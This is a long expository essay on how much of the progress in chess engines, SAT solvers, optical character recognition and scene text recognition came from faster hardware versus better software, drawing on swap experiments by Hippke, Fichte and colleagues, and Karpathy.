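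Six games is a very small sample, and ChessBase, which published the article, sold Komodo. An old program may also make poor use of a new processor. But a score of 5–1 corresponds to a lead of about 280 Elo points, and luck is unlikely to account for all of that. The result is hard to reconcile with the claim that only the hardware had improved.

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (July 2021), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano offered up to $10,000 for a more careful test. The offer led to Hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). Hippke first had Rebel 6, a strong program from the 1990s, play Stockfish overnight. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, which showed that Rebel was weaker but not by how much.

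Hippke then chose two programs closer in age, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. He compared good desktop processors that cost less than $1,000 in each of those years. The older one let Stockfish examine 10 million positions per second and the newer one 78 million, so hardware had improved about eightfold. By varying the thinking time, he found that Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13, with an uncertainty range of 30 to 35. The eightfold increase in hardware speed raised Stockfish 3's rating by 189 Elo points.

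To estimate hardware's share of the progress, Hippke divided the 189 points by the rating gap between the two versions. That gap was 379 points on an independent rating list, which compares many programs, and 631 in the Stockfish team's own tests, which play new versions against old ones. Hippke concluded that hardware explains 30–50% of recent progress in computer chess and software the other 50–70%.

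This calculation probably overstates hardware's share. Both gaps compare the versions on equal hardware, so they measure only the gain from software and exclude the gain from a faster machine. Adding the 189 points to the total lowers hardware's share to between 23% and 33%, assuming the faster machine helps both versions equally.

Hardware's share of the progress can also be estimated from the compute figures, without using ratings. Hardware improved eightfold, which is three doublings, and software improved 32-fold, which is five, so hardware supplied three of the eight doublings in effective compute.

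| Calculation | Hardware's share |
|---|---|
| 189 points out of 379 (independent list) | 50% |
| 189 points out of 631 (Stockfish's own tests) | 30% |
| 189 points out of 189 + 379 | 33% |
| 189 points out of 189 + 631 | 23% |
| 3 doublings out of 3 + 5 | 37.5% |

The results from the doublings also suggest that the smaller rating gap is more accurate. Stockfish 3 gained 189 points from three doublings, or 63 from each. Five doublings at that rate would add 315 points, which is fairly close to 379 but only half of 631. Games between versions of the same program are known to exaggerate differences in strength, and Hippke accepted that this had inflated the larger figure.

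Hippke tested only very fast games, at 30 seconds or less, but expected the result to hold for slower ones. The value of extra compute does depend on how much a program already has. Hippke estimated that a doubling adds about 300 points at very low compute, about 70 in the range where programs usually run, and only about 30 after about ten more doublings.

Another complication is that Stockfish has used a small neural network to judge positions since version 12, and the 32-fold figure leaves out the compute used to train it. Christiano had wanted to use an earlier version. More generally, he warned that modern programs contain knowledge that came from large computers playing huge numbers of games, which makes human programmers' contribution look bigger than it was.

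### Programs fitted to the machines of their day

Christiano's request separated three causes of progress: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. Programmers tune a chess program for the machines people own at the time. A program from 1995 makes good use of a few thousand positions per second, and its programmers had no reason to consider how it would behave with millions. Modern programs are tuned for millions of positions per second rather than a few thousand.

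He therefore proposed two matches. In the first, the old program runs on its original hardware, and the tester finds how little compute the new program needs to beat it. This measures improvement at the job the old program was built for, and may understate it if programmers have stopped writing for slow machines. In the second, the new program runs on modern hardware, and the tester finds how much compute the old program needs to catch up. This measures both general improvement and the new program's better fit to large machines. In Christiano's invented example, the new program needs only 1% of the old hardware, while the old program needs 10,000 times the new hardware. Software would then have improved a hundredfold by the first measure and 10,000-fold by the second.

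Over eight years, it seems to make little difference whether the old program gets more compute or the new one gets less. In a quick check of only ten games, Hippke found that Stockfish 13 could match Stockfish 3 with about a thirtieth of the compute. This is nearly the same factor as when Stockfish 3 was given more compute to match Stockfish 13.

The gain from better chess software over 25 years is large. Fritz won the world computer chess championship in 1995, and Hippke's measurements imply that a modern program could have matched it with about a fiftieth of the compute. When Rebel 6 ran on a 2021 computer, Stockfish 13 needed about an 800th of Rebel's compute to match it. Fritz and Rebel are different programs, but they come from the same period, and the software gain was far larger on the faster machine. Some improvements to neural networks also give larger gains at larger scales.

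Old chess programs hardly compete with today's best, even on modern hardware. Hippke later played Rebel 6 against Stockfish 13 on a rented modern server, which gave Rebel about 200 times the compute of a 1994 Pentium. In 1,911 games, Rebel drew 18 and won none. The extra compute raised its rating by 274 points, about 120 for each tenfold increase, but it was still 941 points behind Stockfish. At that rate it would need nearly eight more tenfold increases to catch up, and each increase adds less as compute grows.

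Together, Hippke's experiments allow a rough four-way comparison of Elo ratings:

| | Desktop of 1994 | Modern machine |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel 6 | 2415 | 2689 |
| Stockfish | about 2850 (version 8) | 3630 (version 13) |

If the machine changes first, hardware accounts for 274 of the 1,215 points gained, or 23%, which is the share Hippke reported. If the program changes first, hardware accounts for 780 points, or 64%. The new program's rating of 2850 on the old machine is the least certain figure, because it comes from a different version of Stockfish and a slightly different computer. Even if that rating were 150 points too low, hardware's share would still be 52% when the program changes first.

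Hippke thought that hardware's share falls as the period gets longer, from about 50% over ten years to about 22% over 25, because extra compute brings diminishing returns. Part of the difference arises because he included the hardware gain in the total for the 25-year figure but not for the ten-year figure. If it is included, the share for 2013 to 2021 is 33%.

### Why ratings over time favor hardware

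Thompson, Ge and Manso reached a very different figure for chess. They fitted a line relating the ratings of programs from 1957 to 2019 to the computing power each one used. Ratings rose by 242 points with each tenfold increase in computing power. Differences in computing power explained 88% of the variation in ratings, leaving 12% for everything else, including better algorithms.

As with language models, better programs and more computing power arrived together, so a line that relates ratings to computing power alone will include some of the software progress in its estimate of hardware's effect. The swap tests suggest that this happened, at least in part. The line predicts a gain of 242 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. Rebel 6 gained only half that, while Stockfish 3 gained about 210 points, so the size of the error depends on the program and on how fast the machine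 already was.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examined the yearly ratings of the Swedish Chess Computer Association from 1984 to 2018. They rose steadily except in 2008, when they jumped by about four years' worth of progress. The association had begun using a faster computer at the same time as a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took first place, so the Swedish ratings alone can't separate the effects of hardware and software. But two other rating lists kept their old hardware and also recorded a large jump, so software must have caused much of it. The average program on the Swedish list gained 120 points, roughly the amount by which the Swedish jump exceeded the others, and that part probably came from the new computer.

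### Logic solvers

A SAT solver (short for "satisfiability") looks for true-or-false values that meet a set of conditions. For example, the conditions might be that A or B is true, that A is false or B is true, and that B is false or C is true. Setting B and C to true satisfies all three. Small cases are easy, but each extra variable doubles the number of combinations, so a formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰. Engineers use SAT solvers to check the designs of chips and programs, and mathematicians have used them to settle open problems.

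*The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues, 2023) describes how the solvers improved. The standard method of the early 1990s, called DPLL, gives one variable a value, works out what follows, and goes back to its last choice when it reaches a contradiction. It can run into the same contradiction repeatedly. Grasp, a solver from 1996, instead worked out which choices had caused the contradiction and added a condition ruling out that combination. In 2001 the solver Chaff combined this kind of learning with a design that took account of how computers handle memory. Solvers of this type could solve some industrial problems up to 100 times faster than any other approach.

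In the time leap experiment by Fichte and colleagues, the 1999 machine had a 467-MHz Pentium III processor and the 2019 machine had a Xeon that ran at 3 GHz. The average scores on the 200 problems hide large differences between solvers, so it helps to look at the best result in each group:

| | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Best old solver | 73 (Grasp) | 93 (siege) |
| Best new solver | 106 (Glucose) | 195 (MapleSat19) |

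The new machine alone adds 20 solved problems and the new solvers alone add 33, for a combined 53, but changing both adds 122. The limit of 200 problems can't explain the difference, because it would reduce the gain from changing both.

Of the 122 additional problems, 69 required both a new machine and a new solver. Hardware's share of the gain is therefore 16% if the machine changes first and 73% if the solver changes first, so no single percentage can predict what more hardware would do without better solvers.

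The interaction between hardware and software is even stronger when Grasp is compared with MapleSat19, the winner of a 2019 competition. Grasp solved 73 problems on the old machine and 76 on the new one, while MapleSat19 solved 77 and 195. Twenty years of hardware added 3 problems to Grasp's total, and 23 years of software added 4 on the old machine, but the two together added 122. Fichte and colleagues had no firm explanation, but they suspected that tuning for modern machines, advanced data structures, and rules for learning and restarting held MapleSat19 back on the old computer. If they were right, this is the adaptation that Christiano wanted to isolate in chess.

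Differences in tuning can't explain everything, though. Fichte and colleagues also ran several generations of solver that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had written in a plain, uniform style, without special tricks for particular hardware. His DPLL solver handled 6 problems on the old machine and 4 on the new one, so it gained nothing from twenty years of hardware progress. His version of the newer learning method went from 31 to 98. When a program simplified each formula beforehand, the DPLL solver handled 45 problems on the new machine, more than the learning solver could on the old one.

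Several choices in the experiment affected how large the hardware and software gains looked. Every solver had to run on one processor with 512 megabytes of memory, so the experiment left out much of what modern hardware offers. Fichte and colleagues also dropped three older solvers that could solve fewer than 20 of the problems even on the 2019 machine, and the oldest solver they kept, Grasp, already learned from contradictions. Weaker old solvers would have made the software gain look larger. The problems came from competitions in 2009 and 2012, several years after the old solvers appeared, so they did not represent the work those solvers were designed for.

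Whether software or hardware comes out ahead depends on how the scores are combined. Individually, the new solvers on the old machine did slightly better than the old solvers on the new machine. But if a problem counts as solved when any of a group's three solvers solves it, both combinations solved 124. In 2020 Fichte and colleagues concluded that there was no clear winner and that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, which three of them co-wrote, cites the same experiment for the claim that "algorithmic progress dominates". The results fit the earlier wording better. With both the new solvers and the new machine, the group of three solved 198 problems, far more than the 124 solved with twenty years of progress in software or hardware alone.

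## Reading printed and handwritten characters

Optical character recognition (OCR) programs have to work out which symbols are in an image of a page, whereas chess programs and logic solvers start with exact symbols. Moravec used OCR as an example of ability following computer speed. He wrote that good programs for most printed and typed text appeared at the end of the 1980s, as widely available computers reached 10 MIPS, and that programs that could learn unusual typefaces from examples appeared as computers passed 100 MIPS. Companies had been selling reading machines for years by then, so these claims can be checked against the record.

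### From templates to the 1976 reading machine

The simplest way to recognize a character is template matching. The program stores a picture of each letter as a template, lays each template over the scanned character, counts the points where they agree and picks the best match. If each template has 16 by 16 points and the program stores 70 of them, recognizing one character takes 17,920 comparisons, which is little work even for a 1-MIPS machine. The method works as long as every "e" looks the same. But letter shapes differed even between makes of typewriter, so templates for one fitted another badly. Banks avoided the problem by printing stylized digits on their checks.

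Feature detectors are less affected by a change of typeface because they identify parts of letters, such as a closed loop or a vertical stroke. A lowercase "b" has a tall stroke on the left and a loop at the lower right in almost any typeface, so a short rule covers many versions of it. For decades programmers designed these detectors by hand.

A group at MIT built a machine to read books to blind people and first demonstrated it in November 1968. The group took advantage of the fact that most books used only a few typefaces. Eden, Allen and colleagues reported in *Cognitive Information Processing* that three typefaces accounted for 62% of the hardcover books American publishers produced that year, and that six typefaces and their close variants covered more than 90%. They trained the system on the most common typefaces, and it identified more than 99.9% of characters correctly. The page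 reader that Troxel described in *Automated Reading of the Printed Page* traced the outline of each character and read about 75 words per minute, slower than normal speech.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, later a well-known forecaster, founded a company in 1974 to make computers read any typeface. He wrote in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) that existing programs could handle only one or two specialized type styles, and that his company solved the problem in 1974. MIT's results suggest the contrast was less sharp, although its system needed training on each typeface. The Kurzweil Reading Machine, announced in January 1976, scanned a page and read it aloud. According to the New York Times' *New library device reads to the blind* (1978), it recognized letters by measuring their geometric shape, and 15 machines existed, priced at $50,000 each.

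The machine's computer was very slow. It ran 250,000 instructions per second (0.25 MIPS) and had 64 kilobytes of memory, according to *The Kurzweil-National Federation of the Blind Reader* (Gashel 2006). Normal speech runs at about 150 words per minute, or 15 characters per second, so a machine that kept up with speech would have about 17,000 instructions for each character, and it would need some of those to work out the pronunciation.

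### Moravec's two dates

Moravec's date for good OCR programs is right for programs that ordinary computer users could buy. The software company Incode dates OmniPage, one of the first OCR programs for personal computers, to the late 1980s. In *optical scanning, cont* (Hockey and Brown, 1989), a pair of messages to a mailing list for humanities scholars, Malcolm Brown named four OCR vendors that would show their systems at one conference that year.

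The ability was more than a decade older and had needed a fortieth of the 10 MIPS. Moravec could answer that the early machines weren't good. The historical study *Federal Support for the Development of Speech Synthesis Technologies* (2023) argues that the reading machine's fame hid its technical flaws and its dependence on federal subsidies. But OCR still had many flaws in 1989. Oxford University's operators, who had used Kurzweil readers for nine years, complained that the current model confused characters such as "m", "rn", "i" and "l" and was almost twice as slow as the previous one. Brown mentioned a typing firm that guaranteed no more than one error in 25,000 characters, and wondered whether scanning was worth the trouble.

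The price of OCR had changed much more than its ability. Nuttall (2012), a legally blind user, recalled that the second generation of the reading machine cost $15,000 and the third $5,000, and that software for a personal computer later cost $1,400. On this evidence, 10 MIPS was roughly the speed of ordinary computers when OCR became affordable, not the speed that OCR required.

Moravec's claim about trainable programs fits the record less well. By his own figures, the computing power available to a single AI program passed 100 MIPS in about 1996. But Oxford began using a trainable reader, the Kurzweil Data Entry Machine, in about 1980. It was built around a minicomputer, and Moravec lists a typical $100,000 minicomputer of the early 1980s at 1 MIPS.

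Thaller (1983), in *Historical Software Issue 8*, describes how an operator trained the machine. It first measured the spacing of the type from a few lines that the operator showed it. It then guessed each letter in further lines while the operator confirmed or corrected the guesses, and it stored the results in a table describing the typeface. After that it read on its own and prompted the operator only when its estimated probability of being right fell below a threshold. Thaller tried it in Hamburg in May 1982 on the printed proceedings of the German parliament of 1848–49. After about a minute and six lines of the old German type, it identified 70% of the characters correctly. After an hour's training on a cleaner book, it read a sample without errors.

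The machine needed a skilled operator. People who used it for production work told Thaller that learning to use it took at least two weeks, and Oxford's staff said they had needed about a year to learn to use it fully. Kurzweil's 1984 manual for the next model listed an automatic training mode and a dictionary that helped to identify characters from context, so the makers were already trying to reduce the operator's work.

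Moravec may have meant a deeper kind of learning, since he added that the newest programs "learn their entire data sets" instead of adjusting hand-built detectors. That kind of learning would fit the mid-1990s better, but a research team had already done it in 1989 on a workstation rated at about 10 MIPS.

### A network for postal digits

LeCun, Boser and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories trained a neural network to read handwritten digits from American mail (*Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*, 1989). Their 9,298 digits came from envelopes that had passed through Buffalo, New York, and they used 7,291 for training and 2,007 for testing. Postal contractors had already found the ZIP codes and separated the digits, which the paper calls "a very hard task in itself". The team then shrank each digit from about 40 by 60 pixels to 16 by 16.

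In the team's previous system, people had laboriously designed the first stages of processing by hand. The new network learned all its connections from the examples. It passed each image through these layers:

| Layer | Units | Connections | Adjustable parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 feature maps of 8 × 8 units | 768 | 19,968 | 1,068 |
| 12 feature maps of 4 × 4 units | 192 | 38,592 | 2,592 |
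| Fully connected layer | 30 | 5,790 | 5,790 |
| Output, one unit per digit | 10 | 310 | 310 |
| Total | 1,000 | 64,660 | 9,760 |

Each unit in the first layer takes input from a patch of 5 by 5 pixels. All 64 units in a feature map use the same 25 weights, so they detect the same small pattern in 64 places. This weight sharing works because a stroke or corner worth detecting in one part of an image is usually worth detecting elsewhere. The first layer has twelve feature maps, so it needs only 12 sets of 25 weights, plus a separate threshold for each unit. Units in the next layer combine patches from eight of the twelve maps, which lets them respond to larger shapes.

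The team trained the network by backpropagation. After each digit, the program compared the output with the right answer, worked backward through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusted the weights slightly. It went through the training digits 23 times, or 167,693 presentations, which took three days on a Sun-4/260 workstation. The finished network misclassified 102 of the 2,007 test digits, or 5.0%. Rejecting the 12.1% of digits with the least certain outputs lowered the error rate on the rest to 1%.

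LeCun and colleagues also tried a plain network with 10,690 connections, each with its own weight, and it misread 8.1%. The two networks had about the same number of parameters, but the one with shared weights did six times as much arithmetic on every digit. The improvement came from software, which worked partly by using more computation. In a companion paper, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989) went further, cutting the parameters to 2,578 and raising the connections to 98,442. That network misread about 4.6% of the handwritten digits, and rejecting only 9% of them lowered the error rate to 1%.

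Training took little computation. At about six operations per connection per presentation, 64,660 connections and 167,693 presentations come to about 6.5 × 10¹⁰ operations. Training AlexNet in 2012 took nearly 8 million times as many. A 1-MIPS machine like the PDP-10, at a tenth of the Sun's speed, could have trained the network in about a month. So a 1970s laboratory could in principle have done it, but backpropagation became widely known only in 1986, and the laboratory would also have had to collect and label thousands of digits.

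A month per attempt would still have seriously slowed the Bell Laboratories team, which tried several designs before settling on one. Slow training was already affecting research in 1989. LeCun and colleagues mention a speech network by Alex Waibel that took 18 days to train on a small supercomputer, so Waibel suggested building such networks from smaller ones trained separately.

Using the trained network was much easier than training it. On a signal-processing chip added to a personal computer, the network classified more than 30 digits per second. The full system processed 10 to 12 per second, mainly because resizing the images was slow. The 1976 reading machine could not have run the network at speaking speed, because the network needed 64,660 multiplications and additions per character, nearly four times the machine's budget of 17,000 instructions. This supports Moravec's weaker claim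 that very slow machines get their best results from finely hand-crafted programs, and that learning is worthwhile when there is computing power to spare.

### The same network 33 years later

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the 1989 network and trained it on a laptop in about 90 seconds instead of three days, so the computer was nearly 3,000 times faster. Because the original digits seem to have been lost, he used the same number of digits from MNIST, a larger and later collection, shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels. He also had to guess at some details that the paper left out. His version made 82 errors on 2,007 test digits, compared with the original 102, so 82 is the fair baseline for his later work.

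He then added later methods one at a time, keeping the same training digits and a network of about the same size.

| Change, added to those above it | Passes through the data | Test errors |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the 1989 network | 23 | 82 |
| Error measure designed for choosing among categories | 23 | 87 |
| Newer rule for adjusting the weights (AdamW) | 23 | 72 |
| Shifting training images by up to one pixel | 60 | 43 |
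| Dropout and a simpler response function for the units | 80 | 32 |

Dropout switches off some units at random during training, here a quarter of those in one layer, so that the network can't depend too heavily on any of them. Together the changes removed about 60% of the errors. They nearly quadrupled the training time, from three days to almost 12 on the 1989 workstation, but the finished network took no longer to read a digit. Karpathy judged every change on the same 2,007 test digits, which probably makes the final result look a little better than it is. Even so, if researchers in 1989 had known these methods, they could have had most of this gain on the computer they already owned.

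More data also helped. Karpathy increased the training set about sevenfold, to 50,000 digits, and tried it with both the old and the new methods:

| | 7,291 training digits | 50,000 training digits |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 methods | 82 errors | 54 errors |
| Later methods | 32 errors | 24 errors |

This amounts to a swap test between methods and data. Better methods alone remove 50 errors and more data alone removes 28, but together they remove only 58. Averaged over the two possible orders, methods account for 40 of the 58 and data for 18. With the SAT solvers, new hardware and new software did far more together than separately. Here the two gains overlap, probably because they fix the same fault. The small network was memorizing its training digits instead of learning what digits have in common. Shifting the images and using dropout both counteract this, as does adding more real examples.

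A faster machine doesn't reduce errors by itself, because the same program with the same data makes the same 82 mistakes whether it runs for 90 seconds or three days. It helps by making other improvements practical. The run with 50,000 digits and the old methods made 100 passes, so it used about 30 times as much computation as the original and would have taken about three months on the Sun. Its improvement counts as a software gain if data counts as software, but in 1989 it would also have required better hardware and money to label the digits. Extra passes alone would not have been enough, since Karpathy found that they made little difference with the original data.

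Speed also matters for finding out what works. The runs in the first table and the one with more data and old methods would have taken the Sun about four months, but they take about an hour at the laptop's speed. Karpathy also tried other ideas that failed. He knew in advance which methods were promising, because thousands of researchers with faster computers had spent the intervening decades testing them. LeCun (2019) wrote in *Deep Learning Hardware* that the available hardware and software tools had "greatly influenced" research on neural networks. Like any swap test, Karpathy's experiment can't show whether anyone would have discovered the later methods on a 1989 machine.

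Some newer hardware and software did not help at this size. An A100, a powerful chip for training AI, ran the original program more slowly than the laptop did, because the network was tiny and handled one digit at a time. Karpathy thought that rewriting the program could speed it up by another factor of about 100. He also shrank a transformer for images to the size of the 1989 network and could not get it to do as well. Ho and colleagues cite his work as evidence that older designs can be more efficient than transformers at small scales. They also list his 60% cut in errors among earlier measurements of algorithmic progress. It is hard to compare with the others, because a cut in errors at a fixed size doesn't show how much compute the new methods save.

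After running out of easy improvements, Karpathy argued that further large gains would need a larger network, which he did not train, and that a time traveler to 1989 would eventually have been stuck without a bigger computer. The field's history gives this some support. In *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) trained a network with about 60,000 parameters on 60,000 digits and got an error rate just under 1%. Karpathy's best result, with a sixth of the parameters and 24 more years of research to draw on, was about 1.2%. The test digits and image sizes differed, so the small gap means little. But more computing and data evidently took the 1998 team about as far as later methods took Karpathy's small network.

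### Why scanned characters suited slow machines

LeCun and colleagues chose digits partly because reading them is "a relatively simple machine vision task". The image is black and white, the digit is usually easy to separate from its background, and there are only ten possible answers. After resizing, every digit also had a known scale and position. The team could therefore use images of only 256 pixels, whereas a photograph from an ordinary digital camera has millions.

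Printed pages are even more regular. A book lies flat on the scanner's glass, its letters are nearly all the same size, and they sit in straight lines with gaps between them. Every "e" comes from the same design, so an operator who corrects a few dozen lines has dealt with most of what appears in the next 300 pages.

Reading machines did badly on irregular pages. According to *OCR* (1986), an assessment based on more than five years of scanning for academics, the Kurzweil Data Entry Machine could learn any script in which the letters do not join. It read up to 30 pages of good text per hour, but dictionaries were difficult because they change typeface so often, and newspapers were unsuitable. Thaller had trouble with "n" and "u" where faint printing had lost the thin line connecting the two strokes.

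Handwriting programs also depended on tidy input. Before working with ZIP codes, researchers tested their programs on digits that cooperative friends had written in boxes. The programs soon got more than 99% right, and the researchers gave up that collection as too easy. By the time they turned to real mail, recognizing a single, well-separated character was the easier part of the job. About half of the companion network's errors came from faulty separation of the digits, which someone else's program had done beforehand, and another quarter came from wrong labels in the test set.

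Later machines used much of their extra speed to read less tidy images. The handheld reader that Gashel described in 2006 combined a digital camera with a pocket computer running at about 500 MIPS, 2,000 times as fast as the 1976 machine. It could read a restaurant menu from a snapshot, but a menu, unlike most text in ordinary photographs, is a flat printed sheet that the user can hold up to the camera.

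## Reading text in photographs of everyday scenes

Software designed for scanned pages works poorly on street photographs, which lack a page's flat surface, even lighting and known scale. In 2013, the organizers of an international contest tested a commercial page reader on words cropped from photographs, and it got only 45.3% of them right. By 2023, the best programs for this task, called scene text recognition, read about 98% of the words in almost the same images, under somewhat easier scoring rules. Chips, methods and training images all improved over those years, and a few controlled comparisons separate some of their effects.

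### Why a street sign is harder than a page

A word in a photograph can be anywhere, at any size and at any angle. If a program searches a photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels at every tenth pixel in each direction, in ten sizes and at twelve angles, it has to check 14.4 million regions. Nearly all of them contain bricks, leaves or sky, and some of those resemble writing. A row of railings, for example, looks much like a string of lowercase l's.

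A word may still be hard to read after the program has found it. Perspective shrinks the letters at the far end of a shop sign, and the lettering around a badge curves. A moving camera blurs the strokes, sunlight reflects off the glass, and a branch can hide some of the letters. Cameras in glasses add lens flare, head movements and hair over the lens (sayrachel, *Building OCR for smart glasses*, 2026).

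Decorative lettering lacks the regularity that made books easy for programs to read. A café's hand-painted sign may be the only example of its lettering. Signs also mix scripts. The shape "P" is one letter in English and a different one in Russian, so a program may need to identify the alphabet before the letter.

In *What Is Wrong With Scene Text Recognition Model Comparisons?*, Baek, Kim and colleagues (2019) divided the usual test images into regular ones, with evenly spaced horizontal letters, and irregular ones, with tilted, curved or blurred words. Programs built around their strongest image network averaged 88.3% accuracy on the regular images and 71.0% on the irregular ones.

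### From photograph to word

To save computation, a typical system first uses a fast network to mark the regions likely to contain text, then a slower one to read only those regions. CRNN, a compact reading network from 2015, needs about 1.4 billion operations per word, roughly as many as AlexNet needs for a whole photograph. Running CRNN in all 14.4 million places would take a 2025 home graphics card more than three minutes, even at full efficiency.

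The next step straightens the word. The program places a row of points along the top edge of the text and another along the bottom, then stretches the image until the two rows form a rectangle. Baek and colleagues found that this step let the program read "POLICE" around a circular logo. On average, it raised accuracy by 3.4 percentage points on irregular images and 1.1 on regular ones.

The program then has to turn the straightened strip into a sequence of letters. One common method divides the strip into about two dozen narrow slices. For each slice, a network estimates the probability of every letter and of a "blank" that represents the space between letters. The program takes the most likely symbol in each slice, merges consecutive repeats and deletes the blanks. If the symbols are S, S, blank, A, A, blank, L, blank, E, E, the result is SALE. The blanks also preserve double letters, because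 two L's with a blank between them do not merge.

Now suppose that blur has almost erased the foot of the L. The network is sure of the other letters, but gives the third a 60% chance of being I and a 40% chance of being L. Judged one letter at a time, the word is SAIE. A program that also knows how common words are can do better. If one word in 1,000 on signs is SALE and one in a million is SAIE, it multiplies the two kinds of evidence:

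SALE: 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.0004

SAIE: 0.6 × 0.000001 = 0.0000006

SALE now wins by about 670 to 1, and on most streets that is the right answer.

The same calculation gives the wrong answer if the sign really reads SAIE, perhaps because that is the owner's surname. Even if the photograph is sharp enough to make I 99% likely and L 1% likely, the program still favors SALE by about 10 to 1. It would read the sign correctly only if the image favored I by more than 1,000 to 1.

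Many programs learn spelling from their training words without an explicit list of word frequencies, because they produce one letter at a time and take the previous letters into account. Baek and colleagues found that such a program could supply the hidden "a" in "Hard". Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scene Text Recognition*, found that learned spelling also causes errors. Programs read the meaningless string "YQJ" as "you", and when a photograph showed only "ight", they tended to complete it as "might" or "light".

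Jiang and colleagues measured the tendency to guess missing letters by cutting the first or last letter off 1,495 images that most programs had read correctly. Accuracy fell by an average of 10.2 percentage points in programs with a built-in language component and by 5.6 in those that decoded the image in slices. The difference matters for license plates and invoice numbers, where a plausible but wrong reading is worse than no reading.

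### The first contests and Street View house numbers

Around 2001 the programmer Kona Macphee was certain that software would never recognize text in photographs of real scenes, and then wrote a program that did. Macphee remembers the program as messy and full of approximations, and thinks it worked only because Macphee knew too little about machine vision to share the field's assumptions. Without test scores, we can't tell how accurate it was. But it ran on the computers of the time, so hardware can't have been the only reason the task looked impossible.

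The field's first measured results were discouraging. In 2003 the International Conference on Document Analysis and Recognition (ICDAR) held "robust reading" contests for finding text, recognizing characters, recognizing words, and finding and reading text together. Only the contest for finding text attracted entries. The best entry found slightly less than half of the text, and slightly more than half of what it marked was text. In 2005 the best entry found about two-thirds of the text.

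Progress in reading the words took longer. In 2011 the best entry read 41.2% of them correctly. In 2013 Google's PhotoOCR read 82.8% correctly on a test set that had hardly changed, since it reused most of the images from 2003. Computers became many times faster between 2003 and 2011, but the added speed did little for programs that relied on hand-designed rules about letter shapes. The page reader's 45.3% in 2013 also suggests that faster computers alone weren't enough, because it ran on the same generation of computers as PhotoOCR.

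Training data was also scarce. The 2003 contest supplied 1,156 word images for training, less than a sixth of the number of digits LeCun's team used in 1989 for a much easier task. PhotoOCR combined Google's own private collection of training data with neural networks and a language model that ran across a data center, so we can't tell from its victory which of the three was responsible.

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, also at Google, showed the role of computing power more clearly in 2013, when they trained a network to read house numbers in Street View photographs. House numbers are a good test of visual recognition because spelling doesn't help, since 204 is as plausible as 209. Earlier systems located the digits, separated them and then recognized each one. Goodfellow's network did all three steps at once, taking in the pixels around a house number and giving one output for how many digits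 it had and one for each of up to five digits.

The public version of the collection contains about 200,000 house numbers. The network got more than 96% of them completely right, and more than 90% on a harder private collection. Human operators are about 98% accurate. The network could match that accuracy on about 95.6% of the public images by leaving out the numbers it was least certain of. Google used the system to read close to 100 million house numbers.

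Goodfellow and colleagues found that accuracy rose as they added layers, and their deepest network, with eleven hidden layers, was the best. Training took about six days on Google's computing cluster. We would expect these results if computing power was limiting accuracy. But the deeper networks could use that power only because the team had so many labeled images of numbers. A university group in 2013 would have struggled to get either the computing power or the images.

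### The CAPTCHA bet

While these researchers were trying to make programs read distorted text, websites were relying on programs being unable to read it. A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that people can solve and programs supposedly can't, and the usual kind asked visitors to type a warped word. Luis von Ahn and colleagues, who developed the idea at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2003 that the puzzles would be useful whether or not programs learned to solve them. Either they would stay hard and keep automated programs out of websites, or someone would write a program that solved them, which would be an advance in AI.

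The websites needed the puzzles to stay hard for computers, but software could solve the simpler ones within the year. In 2003 Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik at the University of California, Berkeley, solved 92% of the puzzles in a system that Yahoo used, and 33% in a harder one. Yahoo's puzzles drew on only a few hundred English words, so knowing the vocabulary helped a great deal. Mori and Malik used a hand-designed method for comparing letter shapes and ran it on ordinary computers, so in this case better software was enough.

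CAPTCHA designers responded by crowding the letters together and warping them further. In 2013 Goodfellow's team applied its house-number method to the hardest category of Google's reCAPTCHA and solved 99.8% of the puzzles. Google announced the following year that it would rely less on distorted text and more on how visitors behaved.

The bet had a weakness that had little to do with chips. A website must generate its puzzles automatically, along with their answers, so an attacker who writes a similar generator can produce as many labeled training examples as their computer can handle.

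Large amounts of training data were not strictly necessary, though. In 2017 Dileep George and colleagues at the company Vicarious solved about two-thirds of reCAPTCHA puzzles with a program that represented the outlines and surfaces of letters separately. On ICDAR's photographs, the program did better than deep neural networks while using about a 300th of their training data. Most researchers kept using neural networks, because by then they could make training images with almost no effort.

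### Synthetic training images

In 2014, Max Jaderberg and colleagues at the University of Oxford found a way to make labeled images of words without anyone labeling them by hand. Their program picked a word, drew it in one of many fonts, added a border or shadow, chose colors, tilted the result as if it had been photographed from one side, blended in texture from a real photograph and added noise. It produced 8.9 million images, each labeled with the word the program had picked.

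A network trained only on these invented images read 90.8% of the 2013 contest's words when scoring ignored capitalization, compared with 87.6% for PhotoOCR, which used Google's private data. The comparison slightly favors Jaderberg's network because it only had to choose each answer from a list of 90,000 English words. Still, an academic group had matched a large company without using its photographs, which strongly suggests that labeled images had been scarce for everyone else.

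Computers in 2003 could already draw words in different fonts, but training a network on the resulting images would have been slow. When Baek and colleagues retrained CRNN in 2019, they used 57.6 million images, counting repeats. Each image took about 4.2 billion operations, including those for adjusting the network, for a total of about 2.4 × 10¹⁷, half as many as AlexNet's training took. A good desktop processor of 2003 could do about 10¹⁰ operations per second, so it would have needed nine months. A good graphics card of 2013 could have finished in less than a day. Both times assume perfect efficiency, so the real ones would have been longer. A determined laboratory with a cluster could have trained one such network in 2003, but it could not have tried dozens of designs.

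By 2019 researchers had published many designs, each supposedly better than the last, but had trained and tested them on different images. Some researchers removed the most awkward pictures from the 2015 contest, leaving 1,811 of 2,077. Baek and colleagues showed that this alone raised CRNN's score from 64.2% to 69.4%. They therefore built 24 designs, including six that others had proposed, and trained and tested them all on the same images.

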